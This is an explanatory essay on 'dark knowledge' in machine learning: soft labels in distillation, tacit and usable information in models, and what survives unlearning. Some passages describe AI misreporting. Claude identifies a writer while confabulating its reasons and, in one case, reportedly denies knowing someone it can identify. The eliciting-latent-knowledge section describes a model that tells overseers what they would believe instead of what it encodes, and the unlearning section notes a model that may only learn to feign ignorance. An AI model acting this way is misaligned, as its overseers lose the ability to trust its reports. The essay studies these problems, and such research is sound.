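# Dark knowledge in machine learning: what models learn but cannot state, and what survives unlearning

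## The meanings of dark knowledge and how each could be tested

In machine learning, dark knowledge is the information in the small probabilities that a trained classifier gives to wrong answers. Geoffrey Hinton popularized the term in 2014. *Dark knowledge*, the slides of a talk by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean from that year, uses a picture of a dog as an example. A group of image classifiers, averaged together, gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, "cat" 0.1, "cow" one in a million and "car" one in a billion. Anyone who uses only the top answer discards the last three probabilities, but they contain a good deal of information about how things look. "Cat" is a near miss, and "cow", though very unlikely, is still a thousand times more probable than "car".

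"Dark knowledge" can also mean, more broadly, things that models learn but that neither people nor the models themselves can put into words. A related worry is that some of what a model learns remains after its developers have tried to remove it.

A case from April 2026 shows the appeal of the broader reading. The journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's language model, and asked who wrote it. Claude correctly named her. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she recounts that it also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a 15-year-old college application essay. It needed about 500 words of her fantasy novel to do the same. She had a friend repeat the test on another computer and ran it herself through the programming interface, with no identifying context. The answer was the same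 each time, according to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026). The reasons Claude gave were often nonsense. It attributed the film review to her partly because the film is supposedly loved by effective altruists, whose movement she belongs to, but she doubts that they love it. She guesses that the model recognizes small habits in her prose and invents the reasons afterwards.

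These tests are informal, and attempts to replicate them have had mixed results. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), who describes himself as a very minor internet writer, reports that Claude reliably identified him from his prose, even though it said in a separate chat that it knew nothing about him. A follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, found that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused the task far more often and never identified him correctly. One of Piper's readers suggested another explanation for her results, which is that she is known for playing this guessing game with models, so her name is a good guess whenever someone plays it. The published tests don't show whether the models relied on that or on her writing habits. Anthropic doesn't have a ready explanation either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on interpretability that when such a system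 does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it makes its choices.

Claude gets the answer right but cannot say how. Whether that counts as knowing how Piper writes depends on which of several properties we mean by "knowing", and each property requires a different experiment.

### Encoded, used and stated

Current AI models are neural networks, which use two kinds of numbers called weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. A large model has billions of them. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they change with every input. A language model turns its last activations into a probability for each possible next word, one word is picked, and the process repeats.

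Information is encoded in a model if some procedure can recover it from the weights or activations. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. Information is used if it affects the model's output. To test this, researchers alter the part of the network that seems to carry the information and check whether the output changes as expected. Information is stated if the model puts it into words when asked.

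One of these can easily be present without another. A probe can find a fact that the network never uses. A model can use a fact and deny having it, as Claude perhaps did with Stevens. It can also give a reason that played no part in its answer. The remark about effective altruists and their films is an example, if Piper's guess is right.

*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction more formally. It defines a model's explicit knowledge as the set of questions and tasks the model can get right, with sufficiently high probability, by generating a reply within a fixed computation budget. Implicit knowledge is whatever any algorithm could compute, within a fixed budget, from the probabilities the model assigns to text. This includes quantities that the model generally cannot report. Training can also shrink explicit knowledge alone, since a model may learn to refuse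 a question that an earlier version would have answered. The definition of implicit knowledge covers only output probabilities, but someone with the weights can also examine the model's internals.

### Tacit knowledge, and reasons people make up

Knowledge that people can use but not state is usually called tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, speakers form grammatical sentences but mostly cannot recite the rules.

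Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge to language models. At the weak end of Davies's scale, a system's behaviour merely conforms to a rule. For example, the behaviour of a network that sorts cats from dogs may fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well on ordinary pictures. At the strong end, the rule is written explicitly in the system, as in an old-fashioned expert system, and a programmer can read it. Tacit knowledge lies between the two, where nobody wrote the rule down but some structure inside the network produces the behaviour the rule describes.

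This idea can be tested. Suppose a network completes a dozen differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It may have memorised each prompt separately, or it may use a single internal structure to answer them all. Altering a shared structure should change all the answers together, whereas altering one memorised link should change only one. Budding's evidence comes from an experiment of this type by Meng and colleagues (2022), who changed a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. When the tower was moved to Berlin, the model wrote of passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

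Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and it leans heavily on one line of model-editing work. Davies thought that neural networks would fail his test because they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee", so he saw no shared property that could send both to the same internal structure. Budding replies that the representations only need to be close. Language models place words with similar meanings close together in a space of numbers, and inputs that lie close together tend to get similar processing. This loosens Davies's condition, and a stricter reader could say that it no longer tests for the same thing. Another objection is that none of this is knowledge, which ordinarily requires beliefs and concepts. Budding leaves that debate aside. Most experiments can be described without settling it, because the terms "encoded" and "used" are enough and neither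 implies a belief.

Research in psychology gives reason for caution about relying on stated explanations. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their own responses. In its best-known case, as summarised in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, passers-by judged the quality of articles of clothing laid out in a row. They heavily favoured whatever lay furthest to the right, although the experimenters had shuffled the order. None of them mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected them, virtually all said no and gave other reasons.

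How much this case shows about introspection is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical reading of it is wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. The argument doesn't seem to remove the mismatch, since position influenced people's choices while they sincerely talked about something else. Piper's exchange with Claude shows the same kind of mismatch, but that isn't evidence of a similar mechanism.

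### Who can state it

When a model uses a piece of information, there are four possible cases: both people and the model can say what it is, only people can, only the model can, or neither can.

| | The model can state it | The model cannot state it |
|---|---|---|
| People can state it | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | An image classifier finds horses by a watermark on the photographs |
| People cannot state it | Steps that expert maths tutors follow but had not spelled out | Whatever it is in Piper's prose that gives her away |

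Budding takes the example of the horse classifier from Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019). The classifier labelled horse pictures correctly, but researchers discovered that it was relying on a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. It outputs only labels, so it could not have described this reliance. Before the researchers looked, no person could have described it either, and the example would have belonged in the bottom right-hand cell. A place in that cell is therefore provisional, because it depends on what people have managed to describe so far.

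The tutoring example is weaker than it looks. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave 320 tutoring conversations to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to write out the steps that expert tutors seemed to be following. Each conversation ended in a pupil's mistake and came with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The study compared the model's steps with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors. Novices who studied the model's steps came 0.517 points closer to the experts' scores, on a ten-point scale, than novices who studied the interview framework.

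GPT-4o also did the scoring, however, with experienced human tutors rating a sample of 40 conversations as a check. The clear gain was in how caring the replies sounded; the two groups of novices did not differ significantly on usefulness. The model's list included "Acknowledge the Student's Effort", which any tutor could put into words, and the interview framework already included encouragement as one option among ten. Cho and colleagues established that the experts had not made this point prominent, but the experiment does not show that they were unable to.

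### A narrow claim and a broad one

Hinton's term comes from work on distillation, in which a student model trains to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger one. The student learns from soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for every class. Ordinary training uses hard labels, which assign 1 to the correct class and 0 to the rest. The dark-knowledge hypothesis is that distillation works because soft labels carry information that hard labels lack, such as which classes resemble one another.

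Research papers use the term in much the same way. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which grew out of the same work as the slides, treats a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of its particular weights, and notes that some wrong answers get far more probability than others. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) defines dark knowledge as what "the relative probabilities of the incorrect outputs" encode. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes it as a dominant explanation of why distillation helps.

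Anyone with access to the teacher's probabilities can read dark knowledge in this sense directly, for example that an image looks more like a cat than a cow. The hypothesis that this information helps the student can easily be tested by shuffling the teacher's probabilities among the wrong answers, so that they no longer reflect any resemblance, and checking whether the student still benefits. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* cites evidence that students can gain even when the pattern among the wrong answers is random. If so, the hypothesis cannot be the whole explanation.

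The broad claim is that some of what a model learns affects its behaviour, but neither people nor the model can currently describe it. "Undescribed structure" is a plainer name for this. No research paper appears to make the claim under the name "dark knowledge". Informal writers use the name somewhat more loosely. At least one blogger has used it for accurate claims that language models produce in ways nobody can follow. The writer Gwern Branwen's website has a *‘dark knowledge (human)’ tag*, with no definition, for articles on topics such as guessing a woman's age from her first name or the political feel of a typeface.

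Budding comes closest in substance to the broad claim. One sense of tacit knowledge in that paper covers structures that guide a system's behaviour and that nobody could describe in meaningful terms "even in principle". Budding qualifies this, rightly it seems, by adding that a structure with no description in everyday vocabulary may have one in a specialist's. The in-principle version is therefore nearly untestable, because there is always another vocabulary to try.

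The version about what people and models can describe at present is easier to test, but it requires three results. Researchers must show by intervention that a structure in the model affects its output, that the best available human description fails to predict what the structure does, and that the model's own account fails too. A good description of one such structure means it no longer counts as dark knowledge in this sense, but doesn't refute the general claim. It is therefore more informative to measure how much of a model remains undescribed, which researchers have only begun to do.

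The two claims are independent. Models might contain a lot of structure that nobody has described even if the dark-knowledge hypothesis is false and distillation helps for some unrelated reason. Soft labels could also work as well as Hinton hoped in a model that people understood completely.

### Getting a model to report what it has encoded

Information that a model encodes but does not state is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, a model learns to predict what a camera will show as it watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal, the model may well have to represent the theft somewhere in its activations to predict that picture accurately. The problem is how the model's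 owners could get a correct answer from it when they ask whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method, training the model on cases where people already know the answer, rewards two different strategies equally. The model could answer from its own representation of the diamond, or it could predict what a person looking at the footage would believe and give that as its answer. These strategies give different answers only where people have been fooled, and nobody can supply the correct answers to train on in those cases.

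Varma (2024) gives a similar motive in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind. People train models to perform well without fully understanding where the performance comes from. Asking the model will produce some answer, so they want a way to check that doesn't rely on the model's words. One hope was to search the activations, without human labels, for something that behaves as knowledge should, for instance by giving a claim and its negation opposite verdicts. The paper of the same title proves that arbitrary features pass the consistency test behind one leading method, contrast-consistent search. In its experiments, the methods tended to pick out whichever feature of the activations was most prominent. A probe that finds a consistent feature therefore shows that the model encodes it, but not that the feature represents what the model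 takes to be true.

### Information that a given reader can use

"Some procedure can recover it" was a loose definition of "encoded", because it leaves open which procedures count. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make that choice part of the measurement. Let X be what an observer sees and Y what the observer wants to predict. Let V be the set of predictors the observer can actually use, each of which turns an observation into probabilities for Y. Then the usable information that X holds about Y is

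I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y|X) is the average surprise of the best predictor in V when given X, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual value of Y. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for the best predictor given no input. Subtracting the first from the second measures how much X helps this observer predict Y. The result is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring X.

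Their motivating example, an encrypted message, shows why V matters. Suppose a page of ordinary text reveals whether an army will attack tomorrow, and the sender has encrypted it with a short key. Y is "attack" or "no attack", equally likely beforehand. Without the message, nobody can do better than fifty-fifty, so the surprise is −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit, and H_V(Y|∅) = 1 for everybody.

The owner of the key has a predictor that deciphers the page and gives the true answer probability 1. Its surprise is −log₂(1) = 0, so the page holds 1 − 0 = 1 bit for her, the maximum. An eavesdropper with an ordinary computer and no key has no predictor that does noticeably better than fifty-fifty, so for him H_V(Y|X) is still about 1 and the page holds about 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

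Claude Shannon's classical measure, mutual information, is the special case in which V contains every possible predictor. It gives the eavesdropper the full bit, because with unlimited computing he could try every key until sensible text came out. (The key has to be short for this to work. A random key as long as the message, used only once, would leave even an unlimited computer with nothing to go on.)

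Processing X can increase its usable information about Y, even though in the classical theory processing can never increase the information X carries about Y. Deciphering the page, for example, raises its usable information for an ordinary reader from about zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues make the same point about neural networks, which turn pixels into features from which even a very simple classifier can predict the answer.

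The definition also makes probe results easier to interpret. A linear probe has a very small V because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a great deal of information but little that a linear probe can use, if the information is encoded in a tangled, nonlinear form. So when a linear probe fails, a more powerful probe may still be able to extract the information. A very powerful probe, however, may succeed by doing deciphering that the network itself never does. A probe's success therefore shows only that the information is encoded, and an intervention is needed to show that the network uses it. The table of who can state what is also about observers, although nobody can write down the set V for a human researcher.

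### Changing what a model has learned

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller dataset, for instance to make it answer politely or write legal prose. Basic fine-tuning can adjust all the model's weights.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights contains nearly 17 million numbers, while a rank-8 addition to it has 65,536 numbers to train. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly.

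Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some chosen data, facts or skills. A developer might want this for private records, copyrighted books or instructions for making a weapon. The easiest check is to ask the model questions, but this tests only what it states. A model that now answers "I don't know" may have lost the fact, or it may have learned to give that answer. Telling these apart requires looking inside the model, comparing it with one that never saw the material, or training it a little more to see how quickly the fact returns. Each of these checks assumes a different reader with a different V. Someone with the weights and an afternoon of computing might recover a whole fact that someone who can only type questions cannot get.

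## Distillation experiments: what a model's probabilities teach another model

To test the dark-knowledge hypothesis, researchers use distillation to train two students that differ only in their labels. One gets hard labels, the other gets a teacher's soft labels, and both are tested on new examples. The student with soft labels usually does better, but the reason is hard to isolate because soft labels differ from hard ones in several ways. They rank the wrong answers, which is the only difference that counts as dark knowledge in Hinton's sense. They also show how confident the teacher was about each example and give the correct answer less than full probability.

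### Temperature and the distillation loss

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the logit for class i, the probability of that class is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose the logits for "dog", "cat" and "cow" are 10, 5 and 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0001. At T = 5 they are about 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. The order is the same, but "cat" is now about twice as probable as "cow", down from about 55 times.

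Raising the temperature changes what a student learns from the teacher's probabilities, even though it adds no information, since anyone who knows T can recover the differences between the logits. An untrained student might give each of the three classes a probability of one third. Training moves each logit in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target. A hard label has a target of 0 for both "cat" and "cow", so both gaps are 0.333 and training pushes the two down equally. With the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, the gaps are 0.327 and 0.333, so the two are still pushed down almost equally. At T = 5 the gaps are 0.09 and 0.23, so training pushes "cow" down more than twice as hard as "cat", and the student starts to learn the difference between them.

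The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. In distillation it usually combines both kinds of label:

L = (1 − α) · H(y, p(1)) + α · T² · H(q(T), p(T)).

Here y is the hard label, q(T) is the teacher's set of probabilities at temperature T, and p(1) and p(T) are the student's at temperatures 1 and T. H(a, b) is the cross-entropy, −Σ a_i log b_i, which is smallest when b matches a. α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the soft labels. The factor T² compensates for the soft term's gradient with respect to the logits, which shrinks roughly as 1/T² as the temperature rises. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

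At very high temperatures, distillation is nearly equivalent to matching the student's logits to the teacher's, which Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already done in 2006. At lower temperatures, the loss gives little weight to classes with very negative logits. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* points out that this could help or hurt, since those logits may be mostly noise or may hold useful knowledge. In its experiments, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a very small student learns better when the least likely classes get little weight.

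### Digits and speech

The 2014 slides by Hinton and colleagues and the paper of the following year report the same basic experiment on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. A large network, with 1,200 units in each of two hidden layers, was trained with strong regularisation (measures that keep a network from fitting the quirks of its training images) and on copies of the images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network trained without regularisation or shifted images made 146 errors. When it also had to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74 errors.

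The small network never trained on shifted images, so the soft labels apparently passed on some of what the large network had learned from them. But the baseline network, which made 146 errors, had no regularisation. Another regulariser might also have removed many of those errors, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ranking of wrong answers.

Leaving out a digit gives stronger evidence. Hinton and his co-authors removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the full test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3. They then raised the student's bias for 3, a constant added to the logit for 3 whatever the image, by 3.5. The student then made 109 errors, only 14 of them on 3s, so it got 98.6% of the 3s right. Another student, trained only on 7s and 8s, got 47.3% of all the test digits wrong. Its error rate fell to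 13.2% after they lowered its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6.

The bias correction cannot itself help the student tell a 3 from an 8, because a bias is the same for every image. Whatever the student used to pick out the 3s must have come from its training on soft labels. Its bias for 3 was too low because the correct answer was never 3 during training. However, the researchers chose the correction that gave the best result on the test images, which include labelled 3s. Tuning one number on 10,000 images can add little information, but it makes 98.6% a best case. The correction also raised errors on the other nine digits from 73 to 95. It had a much larger effect on the student that trained on 7s and 8s, raising its score from 53% to 87%.

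It is also slightly misleading to say that the student had never come across a 3, because every soft label included a probability for 3. Although the student saw no images of a 3, these probabilities indicated how much a given 8, for example, looked like one.

The paper's speech experiment tested soft labels with scarce data. A model of the type behind Android's voice search, trained on about 2,000 hours of English, correctly classified 58.9% of short slices of sound. With only 3% of the data and hard labels, the same network peaked at 44.5% and then got worse. With 3% of the data and soft labels from the fully trained model, it reached 57.0% and stayed there. The fully trained model had also trained on the other 97% of the data, so its soft labels indirectly gave the student information from that data.

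### Other explanations for the gain

These experiments show that soft labels can carry information about resemblance and that a student can use it. The dark-knowledge hypothesis is also meant to explain ordinary cases, where the student has plenty of examples of every class.

The main rival explanation, which some researchers have argued for, is that distillation is mostly a roundabout form of label smoothing, a technique that needs no teacher. In label smoothing, the trainer replaces each hard label with, say, 0.9 for the correct class and an equal share of the remaining 0.1 for every other class, which discourages the network from becoming overconfident. If these researchers are right, the order in which the teacher ranks the wrong answers is irrelevant. Label smoothing cannot explain the result with 7s and 8s, because smoothed labels for those two digits contain no information that would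 help a student distinguish a 0 from a 3. It could still explain most of the gain when the student's training data includes every class.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed a "multi-view" account in 2020. Suppose a car in a photograph is recognisable by its wheels or by its headlights. A network that happens to learn the wheels first can classify most cars correctly, and further training then does little to make it learn the headlights. Another network, starting from different random weights, may learn the headlights instead. A teacher's soft labels can push the student towards features it would otherwise miss. This account makes the dark-knowledge hypothesis more specific, as it explains why information about wrong answers would be useful.

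A third line of work casts doubt on the idea that the student absorbs what the teacher knows. Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that students often disagree with their teachers on test examples, and that closer agreement does not reliably come with higher accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, by Giulia Lanzillotta and colleagues, partly reverses this. When they varied the amount of training data, the students that gained most from distillation also had the largest increases in agreement with the teacher, although agreement was never complete. A student could benefit from copying part of what a teacher does, so imperfect agreement isn't a strong objection to the idea that it absorbs the teacher's knowledge.

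### Shuffling the wrong answers

In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues ran the shuffling test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The students had the same architecture as their teachers, so compression played no part. Some students trained on the teacher's intact probabilities. For others, the researchers kept the teacher's top probability in place and shuffled the rest among the other classes. A third group trained only on hard labels, with each image weighted by the teacher's confidence in its top answer.

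| Network | Teacher's error | Intact soft labels | Shuffled soft labels | Hard labels weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

The students trained on shuffled labels beat their teachers in all four cases, improving by between a quarter and three fifths as much as students given intact labels. Part of the gain therefore doesn't depend on resemblance between classes. Shuffling preserves the teacher's confidence in each image and whether the remaining probability was on one alternative or spread over many. Confidence alone seems to help less. Weighting the hard labels by it helped two of the networks, made no difference to one and harmed the largest.

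But intact labels did best every time, so the ranking of the wrong answers probably contributes something, though how much is unclear. Shuffling removes true resemblances and also adds false ones, such as between a beaver and a bus, which may themselves lower accuracy. A cleaner control would keep the teacher's top probability and divide the rest equally among the other classes. The differences are also small. The smallest gain from shuffled labels, 0.26 points, is 26 of the 10,000 test images, and the table has no error margins.

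Using only two classes also removes the ranking of wrong answers, since there is only one. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits by whether they were greater than 4. A student with four hidden neurons got 88.84% right with hard labels and 95.62% with soft labels from a 512-neuron teacher. With eight neurons, the gap shrank to less than one point. The four-neuron student's gap also shrank, from nearly seven points to under three, when the researchers removed the easily confused digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Even without relative probabilities among wrong answers, soft labels give the student useful information that hard labels lack, because they show how close an image lies to the boundary between the classes, for instance that a particular 4 could pass for a 9.

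Mandal and colleagues also give a theorem on how many neurons are enough to reach a target error rate ε. Let γ measure how cleanly the two classes separate, with small values for hard problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about 1/(γ²ε) neurons are enough with soft labels, and about 1/γ⁴ with hard ones. If γ and ε are both 0.1, these come to 1,000 and 10,000. The theorem doesn't prove that hard labels need ten times as many neurons, because both figures are sufficient but not necessarily the minimum. It also assumes ideal soft labels from an infinitely wide teacher.

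*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compared distillation with label smoothing and with a version of distillation that replaced the teacher's outputs with equal probabilities for every class. Both alternatives matched or exceeded distillation in accuracy, but only the distilled students came to resemble the teacher, particularly in the mistakes they made. This suggests that the students learned the structure in the teacher's soft labels, including its errors, without becoming more accurate as a result.

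### Scarce data and the comparison with label smoothing

Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the teacher matters much more when the student has little data. They trained a teacher on the full CIFAR-100 training set, then trained students on a fraction of it with hard labels, smoothed labels or the teacher's soft labels.

| Share of the data | Accuracy with hard labels | Change with label smoothing | Change with distillation |
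|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 points | +9.8 points |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* concludes that distillation is more than label smoothing. This seems right, because with 10% of the data, smoothing added 0.4 points and distillation added 25.5, a gap too large for softer labels alone to explain.

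The paper also presents its results as further evidence for the dark-knowledge hypothesis, but the comparison with label smoothing gives weaker support. With 10% of the data, the student trains on 5,000 images, but its soft labels come from a teacher trained on all 50,000. Smoothed labels contain no information from the other 45,000. The student could be benefiting from the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other or from its well-judged confidence about individual images. Separating the two would require repeating the shuffling test with 10% of the data, which this comparison does not include. The paper does report that replacing the soft labels with the teacher's top answer reduces the gains, especially for small datasets, but this removes both the ranking and the confidence, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

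A statistical explanation doesn't depend on the answer. A student trained on few hard labels varies a lot with the examples it happens to get, and soft labels reduce that variation. But the student also inherits the teacher's errors, which more data will not remove. This fits another of the paper's findings, that hard labels overtake soft ones once the student has more data than the teacher had. It also fits a test with teachers pretrained on a different, larger image collection, in which distillation beat hard labels by 41.4% to 35.8% on 1,020 photographs of flowers but lost by 81.8% to 75.1% on 75,750 photographs of food.

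The paper's strongest evidence for something like dark knowledge comes from the networks' internal features. In image classification, students trained on soft labels developed features more like the teacher's than students trained on hard labels did, especially when data was scarce. Their features also resembled one another's, even when the students had started from different random weights. The students were trained only on the teacher's outputs, so they developed these similar features without access to the teacher's own. But in language models, distilled students were often less similar to the teacher than ordinary students were.

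### What changes in the student's features

Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, examined those features more closely. They trained 20 large teachers, 20 small students and 20 small baseline networks without a teacher, all on CIFAR-100. From the last hidden layer of each network they extracted the main directions in which activations vary, then grouped the ones that matched across networks. This let them identify the features each network used for each image. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the baselines shared 96. For a typical image, the baselines used about 71 features, the students about 60 and the teachers about 59. The features that the students dropped tended to appear in only a few images.

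This looks like good evidence that soft labels change how a student represents images. It doesn't show that the ranking of wrong answers causes the change, because label smoothing might also discard rare features, and Kang and Kim did not analyse a network trained with it.

Their second result makes the teacher seem less special. They compared the teacher's average probabilities for the wrong classes with the baseline networks' mistakes, such as how often a baseline mistook an otter for a beaver, and found a correlation of about 0.85. Small networks trained on hard labels therefore already confuse much the same classes that the teacher treats as similar. At the level of whole classes, much of the dark knowledge comes from the dataset, and networks learn it with or without a teacher.

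Kang and Kim then made soft labels from a network's own record of which classes it confuses. Every image of an otter gets the same soft label, so the labels keep the resemblance between classes and discard any information about particular images. The Born-Again shuffle does roughly the reverse. When the networks and their baselines all trained for 200 passes through the data, a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, gained 1.0 points, two larger networks of the same family gained 0.3 and 0.2, and a DenseNet lost 0.3. With 300 passes against the baseline's 200, the ResNet-18 improved from 75.9% to 77.1%. These gains are modest, and they should probably have been bigger if class resemblance accounted for most of the benefit of a teacher. This experiment, too, has no label-smoothing control.

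### Distillation in language-model pretraining

Soft labels mean something different in next-word prediction because more than one word can be right. The training text might continue "the cat sat on the" with "mat", and the hard label then treats every other word as wrong, even though "sofa" would also have been fine. Much of the probability that a good teacher gives to "wrong" words is therefore a better estimate of what could come next than the hard label provides. A formal analysis in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) similarly suggests that distillation helps most where the labels vary a lot for similar inputs. To study this in language, the paper sorts text by how uncertain a model is about each next word and compares how many training steps students need with and without a teacher.

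Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, ran the broadest of the recent pretraining tests. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 50 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. They paired it with 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. One teacher matched the student in size and amount of data and differed only in its random seed. It still improved the student's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.0% on text like the training data and by 3.5% on other kinds. Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks rose by 1.5%. These are relative changes, so the accuracy gain is roughly 0.6 of a percentage point on a baseline of about 40%.

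Even a teacher less than half the student's size, trained on fewer tokens, raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3%, but it slightly worsened perplexity. Stronger teachers did not always help more. The benchmark gain from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 4.3% when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens and fell to 2.8% at 300 billion. Lu and Liu conclude that teacher and student need to be compatible. For each type of evaluation, they report the best result from six settings of the weight α, which probably overstates all the gains somewhat.

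A teacher with no advantage in size or data is unlikely to help by passing on superior knowledge. Its soft labels may help by averaging out the randomness in which word comes next, or by pointing the student to features it missed because of its random initialization, as Allen-Zhu and Li's account would predict. The main experiments include neither label smoothing nor shuffled labels, so they can't show which explanation is right. The benefit also seems to vary by ability. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) finds that distillation helps reasoning more than remembering facts.

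### Recovering labels that only the teacher had memorised

Soft labels can carry memorised facts, including ones unrelated to the examples they are attached to. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) showed this in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* by training teachers on random inputs with random labels. Such data has no pattern to learn, so a teacher that gives the right labels must have memorised them. They then trained students on a teacher's soft labels for some of the examples and tested them on the rest. The students beat chance on these held-out examples without ever having received their labels, and in some settings they got every one right.

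To see how this is possible, suppose the teacher has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and computes the logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). A positive logit means "yes" and a negative logit means "no". The teacher has memorised arbitrary answers to three inputs, and the student gets soft labels for two of them.

For the input (1, 0), the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.881, which corresponds to a logit of 2, so w₁ = 2. For (1, 1), it gives 0.731, which corresponds to a logit of 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The student now has the same weights as the teacher. For the third input, (1, 3), it computes 2 − 3 = −1 and answers "no", as the teacher does. Hard labels would have been "yes" for both of the first two inputs. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit those labels, and many of them give "yes" for the third input.

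In general, d soft labels fully determine a teacher of this kind with d weights, provided the inputs are not redundant. By Thomas Cover's classical theorem, such a teacher can memorise about 2d random labels. A teacher can therefore memorise more than d labels, and soft labels for only some of them can be enough to reconstruct it. For example, if a teacher with 1,600 weights has memorised 2,400 random labels, a student given soft labels for 80% of them has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknowns. The student can solve for the weights and then work out the other 480 labels. In the experiments, near-perfect recovery with an 80% share began when the teacher had memorised about 1.26 labels per weight, close to the predicted 1.25 (1/0.8). Below that point, the student recovered only some of the held-out labels.

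The calculation depends on the student having the same form as the teacher. Networks with a hidden layer behave less simply. Behrens and Zdeborová found that such a student can end up memorising the soft labels it was given, which reveals a little about the held-out examples. With enough soft labels, it can also suddenly start reproducing the teacher's whole function during training.

Temperature affects what the student learns from soft labels. Near T = 0 the soft labels become hard labels, and at extremely high temperatures they become uniform, so both extremes destroy the information. In between, a higher temperature makes the student copy the teacher's function more closely. Behrens and Zdeborová ran an experiment on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. They stopped training some teachers when the teachers had memorised 3,830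 of the 12,769 possible sums but had not yet learned to add. At T = 10, students that trained on enough of the memorised sums got the remaining memorised ones right, but they did as badly as the teacher on sums it had never trained on. At T = 0.1, where the soft labels are almost hard, students with enough data learned to add and outperformed the teacher.

These results widen the known range of information that soft labels can contain, but they don't support the usual form of the dark-knowledge hypothesis. When labels are random, no class really resembles another, so the student recovers information about the teacher's own weights. The results also don't show that this leakage explains the gain from distillation on ordinary data.

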